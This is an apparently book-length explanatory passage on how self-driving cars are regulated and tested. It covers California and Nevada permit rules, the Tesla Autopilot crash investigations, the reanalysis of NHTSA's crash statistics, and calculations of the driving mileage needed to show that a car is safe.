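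California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015) describes a much more demanding test than Nevada's. The manufacturer would choose the testing organisation, but neither could own a share of the other, and the testers could not have helped to develop the technology. The test would have to cover the range of roads, traffic, light and weather in which the car was meant to operate. A single "critical driving error", meaning a manoeuvre that endangered the public, would end the test. Such errors included any that forced the driver into an emergency takeover, defined as one that needed braking of 0.2 g, enough to stop a car from 50 km/h in about seven seconds. After correcting the fault, the manufacturer would have to repeat the whole test.

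Repeating the full test suited trained software, since retraining a network to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. Once a car had its permit, however, the draft required a new test only for a change that let the car drive in a new kind of area, perform a new manoeuvre or ignore an earlier restriction. A manufacturer could apparently replace every weight in the pedestrian classifier without another test, provided the car was still meant to do the same things. The required safety plan also had a gap, because the draft defined a hazard as harm from malfunctioning technology, and a classifier that mistakes a person for a post may not have malfunctioned.

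### Google's objection

California's draft rules ruled out the car Google was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Google's spokesman said the company was "gravely disappointed" (Pritchard, 2015, *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars*). Urmson objected that the rule excluded people who need to get around but cannot drive (The Next Web, 2015). Several blind people made the same point at a public workshop in January 2016.

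Urmson also disputed that a driver would make the car safer. In a post that Stark quotes in *Google's Chris Urmson Blogs at California's DMV*, Urmson cited Google's own testing as a reason not to rely on drivers. Robohub's *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015) explained that Google considered the handover between software and a person dangerous in itself.

According to Pritchard (2016), in *Regulators get input—sort of—on self-driving car rollout*, the department's lawyer, Brian Soublet, answered that its focus had to be the safety of everyone on the road. In its summary, the department said manufacturers needed more experience testing driverless cars on public roads before the public used them. This condition was sensible, but nobody could meet it in California because the 2014 rules required a driver in every test car. The new draft went further, barring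 cars that could drive with nobody inside from both testing and public use.

Google had a strong case against relying on customers to take over, because they would probably do so more slowly than its trained safety drivers. But this didn't show the car was safe without a driver, since by Google's own count its safety drivers were still preventing contacts. The evidence on both sides suggested the cars were not ready for the public, and Pritchard noted that no manufacturer had claimed they were.

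### Why California gave up on the driving test

Google and the established carmakers both wanted to certify their own cars, as they did under federal law. At an earlier workshop, a Google manager argued that regulators should look at the company's own safety process instead (Government Technology). Carmakers warned that different testers might apply different standards, giving some companies an advantage (Government Technology). R Street Institute's *California gets it very wrong on self-driving cars* pointed out that no suitable testing organisations existed.

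California's DMV dropped the third-party test because, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), it could not write pass-or-fail criteria for all testers to use, and results would have been inconsistent. The draft defined failure, but it was harder to decide how much driving without a critical error would show that a car was safe. Many commenters doubted that a demonstration could show this at all.

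The department also removed the requirement for a driver in a revised draft in 2016. From 2 April 2018, it could issue permits for driverless testing and public use (CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*).

### comma.ai and the limits of a permit

These rules were written for companies with fleets and staff test drivers. In December 2015 George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, showed a reporter an Acura he had converted at home. Its software had learned motorway driving from recordings of Hotz at the wheel. California's DMV wrote to him that testing such a car on public roads required a permit.

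Whether Hotz's car needed a permit depended on whether it counted as an autonomous vehicle. Both states excluded driver assistance from their definitions, so a system that needed constant human supervision required no permit, even if a neural network did the steering. Hotz's company, comma.ai, next announced such a system, the comma one. The $999 device would replace the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras and control steering and speed on motorways while the owner watched the road.

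On 27 October 2016 NHTSA ordered comma.ai to explain how the device worked and how the company had tested its safety. The agency doubted that telling owners to pay attention would be enough, since some were likely to rely on the device too much. The company faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it didn't answer within two weeks. NHTSA had not found a defect or banned the device, but Hotz cancelled it the next day. A month later the company published its driving software, openpilot, for free. It later sold hardware on which owners could install openpilot themselves, so each owner decided whether to use it on the road.

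### Permission in 2026

California now has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. The 2012 conditions for testing with a driver remain in the statute (California Legislature (2026)). The rules adopted in April 2026 also allow heavy automated lorries on the roads, which the 2014 rules had excluded, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The version the department proposed in 2025 required 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. It also required a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. Nevada's law now allows fully automated cars to drive without a human driver in some circumstances (Nevada Legislature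 (2026)).

Manufacturers still certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, most of which were written for human drivers. In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how those standards applied to a car that only software could drive. NHTSA agreed to treat the software as the driver for some purposes, but said it could not remove requirements such as a brake pedal by reinterpreting the standards (NHTSA, 2016). A manufacturer that wants to leave out required controls needs an exemption or a change to the standard. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

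Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations require type approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in 2023. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the car tested on a track and in traffic. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a broader draft regulation for automated driving, which combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after sale.

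## Tesla Autopilot and the Florida crash: the 2015 release and its first US investigations

Autopilot counted as driver assistance, so Tesla needed no permit from Nevada or California to release it. On 14 October 2015 Tesla made the software available to as many as 60,000 Model S owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Unlike Google's safety drivers, these owners were ordinary customers, who learned about the system from the screen, the manual or their own experiments. Seven months later one of them died in Florida when his car ran under a lorry without braking. Two federal agencies investigated and disagreed about whether the car's design was partly to blame.

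### An update for cars already sold

The cars already carried the sensors that Autopilot needed. Electronics360's *Tesla Begins "Autopilot" Software Updates* (2015) lists a forward-facing camera, a forward-facing radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which detected objects up to 16 feet (5 metres) away on every side. The camera system used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, whose trained classifier recognised other vehicles. Tesla's software combined the results and controlled the steering, motor and brakes. Tesla sent the update over the air, so owners did not have to visit a dealer.

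Autopilot had two main functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver chose and slowed behind slower vehicles. Autosteer kept the car centered in its lane, using the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. With both on, the car was at Level 2 on SAE's scale, so the driver had to watch the road constantly.

Tesla gave owners a mixed message. In a blog post quoted by GPS World, it compared Autopilot to the systems airline pilots use in clear conditions, but added that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". At the launch, Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the software a beta, or trial version, and urged great caution. Quartz's *A Tesla was involved in a fatal crash while in autopilot mode* quotes him as adding that people would eventually not need to hold the steering wheel, or even have one.

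### Hands on the wheel as a sign of attention

*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how version 7.1, the one in the Florida car, checked that the driver was paying attention. The system measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the weight of the driver's hands was enough to register. If it detected no torque for some time, it displayed an instruction to hold the wheel.

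NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the regulator's own investigation, describes the remaining warnings. A chime sounded after another 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, the car slowed down in its lane. Touching the wheel at any point ended the warnings, and the driver could do this as often as necessary.

Above 45 mph (72 km/h), the first warning came after one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At lower speeds, it came only if the car took a bend quickly enough. At 74 mph (119 km/h), a car would cover almost 11 km before it began to slow if the first warning came after five minutes and the warnings then ran for their full 30 seconds.

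Steering-wheel torque can be a misleading measure of a driver's attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road carefully with both hands in their lap. The NTSB called torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging attention because driving is mainly a visual task. Some carmakers were turning to cameras that watch the driver. The 2018 Cadillac CT6, for example, tracked the driver's head position with infrared light.

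According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves only by slip roads. The software didn't enforce this, so a driver could switch Autosteer on wherever the camera found adequate lane markings.

### The crash near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving his 2015 Model S east on US Highway 27A, near Williston in northern Florida. The road had two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but side roads and driveways opened directly onto it. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The NTSB and NHTSA reconstructed the last minutes from the car's data and the shape of the road.

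| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | The trip begins |
| 6.2 minutes | The driver switches Autosteer on for the last time |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | The driver raises the set speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | The car comes over a rise 345 metres from the junction |
| At least 7 seconds | The lorry is visible to the driver, by NHTSA's reconstruction |
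| 0 | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph, with no braking or steering by car or driver |

The speed limit was 65 mph (105 km/h). The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and travelled another 277 metres through two fences and into a utility pole. The car's driver died, and the lorry driver was unhurt.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped. A car at 74 mph covers 232 metres in seven seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it stops in about 118 metres. That would have left the driver more than three seconds to realise that the lorry was not going to give way. A driver following the lorry told investigators that he had seen the Tesla for several seconds and thought it would need to slow down.

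Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. Each detection followed a displayed warning to hold the wheel. Six of the warnings continued to a first chime, and none reached the second. The pattern suggests that the driver knew how to satisfy the check, but it doesn't show where he was looking.

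The NTSB could not establish what had distracted the Tesla driver. Phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash, but his phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged to examine conclusively. The lorry driver, who had a duty to give way, had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but investigators could not tell whether it had impaired him.

### Why the brakes stayed off

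The car braked automatically only if the camera and the radar both detected an obstacle, and each missed the lorry for a different reason.

According to NHTSA, Mobileye's chip recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends. This suited a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions, because a vehicle ahead in the same lane normally shows its rear. The side of a trailer looks like a long, plain rectangle with open space beneath it, and NHTSA noted that it would not have counted as a true target in the chip's dataset.

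Tesla emphasized the lighting instead. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), it said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The light may have contributed, but NHTSA's explanation doesn't depend on it, since a classifier trained on rear views could have missed the trailer under a dark sky too. The camera's images couldn't be used to determine whether the light mattered, because those that investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

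The radar's difficulty follows from what it measures. For an object straight ahead, the radar detects the closing speed:

closing speed = speed of the car − speed of the object along the road.

The Tesla was travelling at 33 metres per second. If a lorry ahead had been doing 25 metres per second in the same direction, the closing speed would have been 8 metres per second, which would have shown that the lorry was moving. A lorry crossing at a right angle has no speed along the road, so the closing speed is 33, the same as for a bridge or a road sign. Car radars of the period were also poor at measuring height, so a car that braked for every echo of this kind would have braked for overhead bridges. NHTSA said the radar system was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Tesla said the trailer's radar signature would have resembled that of an overhead sign.

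According to Tesla's statement in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, since January 2016 Autopilot could also brake for an object it could not classify if the object interrupted the camera's view of the ground ahead. This function also required a matching radar signal. The bottom of the trailer was lower than the car's headrests but well above the road, so the camera may still have had a view of the ground beneath it.

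Volvo's first pedestrian brake had also needed both sensors to agree. Under that rule, training the classifier on side views of lorries would not have been enough to prevent this crash, because the radar would still have had to confirm the lorry.

### The track tests

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Engineers drove both cars towards targets representing stopped, slower and braking vehicles. They repeated the tests with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with cruise control and lane centring together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these rear-end tests, and the cruise control generally braked early enough that emergency braking was not needed.

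The engineers then tested both cars with a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed their path or turned left in front of them. Neither car responded effectively. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers whether their automatic brakes could handle crossing traffic, and none said it had designed them to do so in any model up to 2016. The American braking project of 2011 had excluded the same situations as too difficult.

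These tests show that Tesla's emergency braking was normal for its time. They provide much less evidence about Autopilot as a whole, because they did not compare how long each car would let a driver ignore the road.

### No defect, but a design that contributed

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, and the NTSB adopted its report that September. They largely agreed about the facts.

| | NHTSA | NTSB |
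|---|---|---|
| Powers | Can order a recall | Can only recommend |
| Main question | Do these cars have a safety defect? | What caused this crash? |
| Failure to brake for the lorry | Outside the system's expected performance | The system was not designed to identify crossing traffic |
| The driver's inattention | Uncommon for so long, but foreseeable | The result of relying too much on the automation |
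| The check on the driver | Tesla had dealt with the risk of misuse | Not an effective way to keep drivers engaged |
| Use on unsuitable roads | The driver must decide | The car should prevent it |
| Outcome | No defect identified | The design contributed to the driver's overreliance |

NHTSA judged whether the braking system was defective by asking whether it had performed as designed. By that standard, a system designed for rear-end collisions does not fail when it doesn't respond to a lorry from the side. Safety engineers now classify hazards that arise without a malfunction under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

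The decision on the driver is harder to defend. American law can treat a risk as a defect even if it arises from misuse, as long as the misuse is foreseeable. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered, and learned that the engineers had thought of drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. The agency accepted that Tesla's measures had dealt with the unreasonable part of this risk. Yet it also wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind", and that distraction lasting more than seven seconds was foreseeable. By the summer of 2016, Tesla's customers had driven 130 million miles (209 million km) on Autopilot, far enough for even uncommon lapses to occur many times.

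NHTSA had evidence to support closing the case. In most of the other crashes it reviewed, the danger had developed in less than three or four seconds, and the agency judged that an attentive driver would usually understand such situations better than the system. Some of the crashes began when another vehicle struck the Tesla with little warning. Tesla had also tightened its warnings by then. NHTSA stated that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

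The NTSB's best argument was that the car already had map data showing what kind of road it was on. Autopilot had held the driver to 5 mph above the speed limit on an undivided two-lane road earlier that afternoon, but it would have allowed up to 90 mph (145 km/h) on US-27A. Tesla could have used the same data to keep Autosteer off roads with crossing traffic. The driver would then have had to steer for himself on US-27A, and would probably have watched the road more.

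Tesla's descriptions of suitable roads were inconsistent. The manual mentioned limited-access roads, which would exclude US-27A. But Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, which US-27A appears to fit. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, called the manual's wording ambiguous and pointed out that few owners read it. He also criticised the name "Autopilot", because airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but a member of the public may conclude that the car needs no attention.

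The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect when drivers are inattentive. It also wanted a standard set of crash data. Only Tesla's software could read the records from the Florida car, so investigators depended on the company to retrieve and interpret the evidence about its product.

### Tesla, Mobileye and the new warnings

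Tesla defended Autopilot by saying that the Florida death was the first known one in just over 130 million miles of the system's use, while the United States had one road death for every 94 million miles. A rate based on one death is extremely uncertain, and this one is compatible with a true rate of anything from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The national figure also covers vehicles of every age on every kind of road, whereas Tesla's cars were new and Autopilot was meant for motorways.

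Mobileye answered that automatic braking at the time was meant for rear-end collisions and that, from 2018, its own systems would detect vehicles turning across the path. The two companies soon parted. In September 2016 Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said his company had ended the relationship because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replied that Mobileye had criticised Autopilot only after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system (Reuters, *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye*, 2016).

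Mobileye then alleged more specifically, in a securities filing, that it had raised concerns about hands-free driving from May 2015 and that Musk had promised Shashua that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Reuters' *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016) could not verify that these exchanges took place, and both companies had commercial reasons for their versions. But the car's data confirm the substance of Mobileye's complaint, since they show that Autopilot let the Florida driver go nearly six minutes without touching the wheel.

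Tesla released version 8 that month. On a fast road, the first warning now came after three minutes behind another vehicle, or two minutes with a clear road ahead. A driver who received three warnings lost Autosteer for the rest of the trip or for an hour. Musk said these and other changes would probably have prevented the death.

The new timing alone would not have helped. The driver's last recorded action, setting the speed, came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If the clock restarted at that moment, the two-minute warning would have been due nine seconds after the impact. The limit of three warnings might well have helped, because he had already ignored the displayed message on six occasions until the chime sounded. Under the new rule he would probably have lost Autosteer earlier in the trip, or changed his behaviour to keep it. A United Nations regulation then due to take effect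 in 2018 was much stricter, requiring a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and making the system switch itself off after a minute.

### The "almost 40 percent" claim

According to NHTSA's closing report, the rate of crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. Tesla promoted the finding (Insurance Journal, 2019). But according to a footnote, the rates covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use, so even a correct figure would not have shown how safe the cars were with Autopilot steering.

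NHTSA published no crash counts or mileages. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, requested them in February 2017, sued the government for them that June and received them in November 2018. It published its findings in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

| | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
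| Airbag crashes, all cars | 86 | 192 | |
| Miles counted, all cars | 64.8 million | 235.9 million | |
| Crashes per million miles, all cars | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Crashes per million miles, the 5,714 cars with complete mileage | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |

The problem was the mileage data: NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla seems to have supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, the two readings were identical, so the mileage at installation was known. For another 8,881, the readings differed, and NHTSA left the miles between them out of the periods before and after installation.

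This can produce a false improvement in the crash rate. Suppose a car's odometer read 2,000 miles at the last reading before Autosteer was installed and 8,000 at the first reading after, the installation actually happened at 5,000, and the latest reading is 20,000. NHTSA's method counts only 2,000 of the 5,000 miles before installation and 12,000 of the 15,000 after it, but it counts all the crashes. The earlier crash rate is then 2.5 times too high and the later one only 1.25 times too high. In a fleet of such cars, Autosteer would appear to halve the crash rate even if it had no effect.

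A small number of missing miles could explain the published result. If the cars had driven 41 million uncounted miles before installation, an average of about 930 miles per car, the two rates would be equal. Quality Control Systems found that most of the uncounted mileage belonged to cars with the least recorded driving before Autosteer, where it would distort the earlier rate most.

Another 14,791 cars had neither reading. NHTSA assumed that they had been sold with Autosteer and assigned all their miles to the later period. But its data included three airbag crashes in these cars before Autosteer, so the assumption was wrong for at least some of them.

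The reanalysis discredits the 40% claim, but it does not establish that Autosteer made crashes 59% more frequent. The cars with complete mileage data were only 13% of the total and were not a random sample. They were also older during their later miles and had received other software changes. The company's statistical model is another reason for doubt, because it implied that the farther a car had driven, the less likely it was to have had an airbag crash. Quality Control Systems itself added the condition "if these data are to be believed".

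Tesla cites a 2018 analysis of insurance records by the Highway Loss Data Institute, in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims. Claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change significantly. The comparison covers all driving, not just the miles driven with Autopilot on.

### The same crash again

On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a lorry pulled out of a farm's access road to cross the highway. According to the NTSB, the car hit the trailer and one person died. As in Williston, the car passed under the trailer without braking, on a divided road that was open to crossing traffic.

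The repetition is more significant because the crashes differed in other ways. Tesla had replaced Mobileye's chip with its own vision system, so the car used a different classifier. The driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, so a warning that took minutes to appear could not have helped. A restriction on the roads where Autopilot could operate, which the NTSB had recommended 18 months earlier, would have applied in both cases.

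Other crashes involved stationary obstacles. In January 2018, after the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, a Model S on a motorway in Culver City, California, hit a fire engine parked across its lane. The NTSB recorded no injuries. Two months later, a Model X on Autopilot hit the damaged end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers that crash.

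NHTSA eventually came to agree with much of the NTSB's view. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 reported crashes. The agency excluded 489 because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
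| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 |

Foreseeable misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA found that drivers trusted Autopilot more than comparable systems because it was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving, yet its monitoring of the driver was weak. It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The review included no mileage, so it can't be used to compare Autopilot's crash rate with that of human drivers. But it established that the misuse NHTSA had considered acceptable in 2017 was a recurring cause of crashes.

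In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its American cars with Autopilot, about two million, to add stronger warnings through a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update was sufficient.

### Courts and regulators in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving Autopilot. In Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, the driver of a Model S had bent down to look for his phone when the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* that the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and awarded about $43 million in compensation and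 $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

Tesla has appealed, and the case was still before the court in November 2026. The company argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, arguing that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The jury's division of fault resembles the NTSB's reasoning about Williston, where an inattentive driver and a design that permitted the inattention both contributed to the crash.

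NHTSA has turned its attention to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to sell* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency upgraded an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The agency was examining nine crashes in fog, glare or other poor visibility in which the software had not warned drivers soon enough that the cameras were failing to detect hazards. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of them. These cars rely on cameras alone, so radar can no longer override a correct detection, but it also can't detect an obstacle hidden by fog. A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights while using the system.

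## How many miles would prove a car safe

Nevada required 10,000 miles of automated driving before a company could test on its roads, and Tesla defended Autopilot by citing 130 million miles and one death. Americans drive almost 100 million miles for every road death, so even a dangerous car will usually cover a few million miles without killing anyone. NASA researchers described this problem for aircraft software in 1993. By 2016, researchers in Germany and the United States had worked out that no car developer could realistically drive far enough before release to show that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did.

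### Software that almost never fails

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered programs whose failure can kill, such as flight controls. A typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p, the chance that it fails within t hours is

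P = 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A program that barely meets the requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Developers can measure how fast a program improves as they repair its faults, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

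Car software can match human drivers while being far less reliable than aircraft software has to be. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), the American death rate in 2013 was one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, about 2,700 times the failure rate allowed in the aircraft example. That rate is just outside the range that Butler and Finelli said testing could not measure, so tests with a large enough fleet could in principle measure it.

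Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, estimated how much driving it would take to prove a car safe in Germany. The country had 3,375 fatal accidents in 2012, or one per 210 million km. A car that drove three times that distance without a fatal accident would show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than average. But a car of average safety would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and it would have to be 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance.

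A test that allows some accidents is fairer but requires more driving. A car twice as safe as the average would have a roughly even chance of passing a test of 2.1 billion km that allowed up to five fatal accidents. On the autobahn, where fatal accidents are on average 662 million km apart, the distance rises to 6.6 billion km. Motorways are among the easiest roads to automate, but they need the longest test because human drivers rarely have fatal accidents there. For comparison, Mercedes-Benz had driven 36 million km to test a new E-Class.

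### The formula for a perfect record

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their report became the standard reference on the subject.

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). If that chance is only 5%, a fleet with rate r would rarely achieve a clean record over n miles. A fleet that does achieve one has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the required distance follows from setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C:

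n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. That figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the 2013 rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

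By the same formula, Google's early record could prove little. Its test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. Dividing 3.0 by 1.3 million gives an upper limit of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, or 211 times the human rate. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without a death.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

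A perfect record is the quickest proof, but a large fleet will eventually be involved in a death. It then has to show that its rate, r_car, is lower than the human rate, r_human. Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = r_car × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (r_human − r_car))².

Showing that a car is 20% safer would take 11.3 billion miles of driving. This assumes a test with at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the car safer and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

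Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99, a difference of 25. Chance alone typically moves the car's count up or down by about ten, the square root of 99. The difference is about two and a half times that, just enough to meet both conditions. Over a tenth of the distance, the expected counts would be 12 and 10, too close to tell apart. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the mileage needed, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

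More frequent events need much less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event, to show the car is no worse | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

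### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every mile as equally risky and independent of the rest. But faults often depend on a particular scene, like the iron fence that set off Honda's brakes, and a fleet that never encounters that scene can drive any distance without revealing the fault.

The test roads must also resemble the roads where customers will drive. Millions of miles around Mountain View provide little evidence about driving in snow. The software must stay the same too, because miles driven before an update are evidence only about the earlier version, and developers update their software far more often than once in 275 million miles.

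The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 in 2022. At that rate, the required distance without a death falls from 275 million miles to 224 million, even if the self-driving cars have not improved.

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong. But he defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers (Strigini, 2025). If a company has driven too few miles even when every mile counts fully, it has certainly driven too few when some miles count for less.

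### Other kinds of evidence

Counting crashes instead of deaths would shorten the test. In another mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could complete such a test in a year. Seat belts and airbags would still protect people in a driverless car, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

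Using crashes as a proxy for deaths also requires a stable ratio of deaths to crashes. If a car has half as many crashes as a human driver but each is three times as likely to kill, deaths rise by 50%. This could plausibly happen with trained software, because a system that avoids nearly every minor collision may still fail to brake for the side of a lorry. Crash counts are a good early warning, but the ratio has to come from experience with the system.

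Simulation can supply test miles cheaply. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which Autoware Universe, a freely available driving program, made about 6,000 runs in traffic. The program crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave it perfect information about surrounding objects, so the test left out errors in trained perception. Showing that a program is unsafe is also much easier than showing that it is very safe. A very safe car would have few simulated crashes, and these may depend mostly on how the simulator models other road users, which was also the weak point of Google's simulated takeovers.

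Waymo, formerly Google's project, used simulation in a more targeted way, reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituting its own software for one of the drivers. Waymo's crash-record web page, *Safety Impact*, reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes, but it is no evidence about mistakes that only software makes, since those do not appear in records of human crashes.

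Scenario tests cover dangerous situations and skip the uneventful miles between them. If all the danger lay in one mile out of every thousand, testing only those miles would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000. This works only if engineers know which miles those are and how often each occurs. They can extract critical situations from recorded drives, but the test results won't reveal any they leave out, and Wachenfeld and Winner noted that nobody had a valid measure for deciding which situations were critical enough to keep.

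A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers knew before the driving began. Strigini considers this more realistic than RAND's method, since nobody puts a car on the road without other reasons to trust it. In a simple version, engineers express their earlier evidence as if they had already seen a deaths in b miles. After x deaths in n further miles, the estimated rate is

(a + x) ÷ (b + n).

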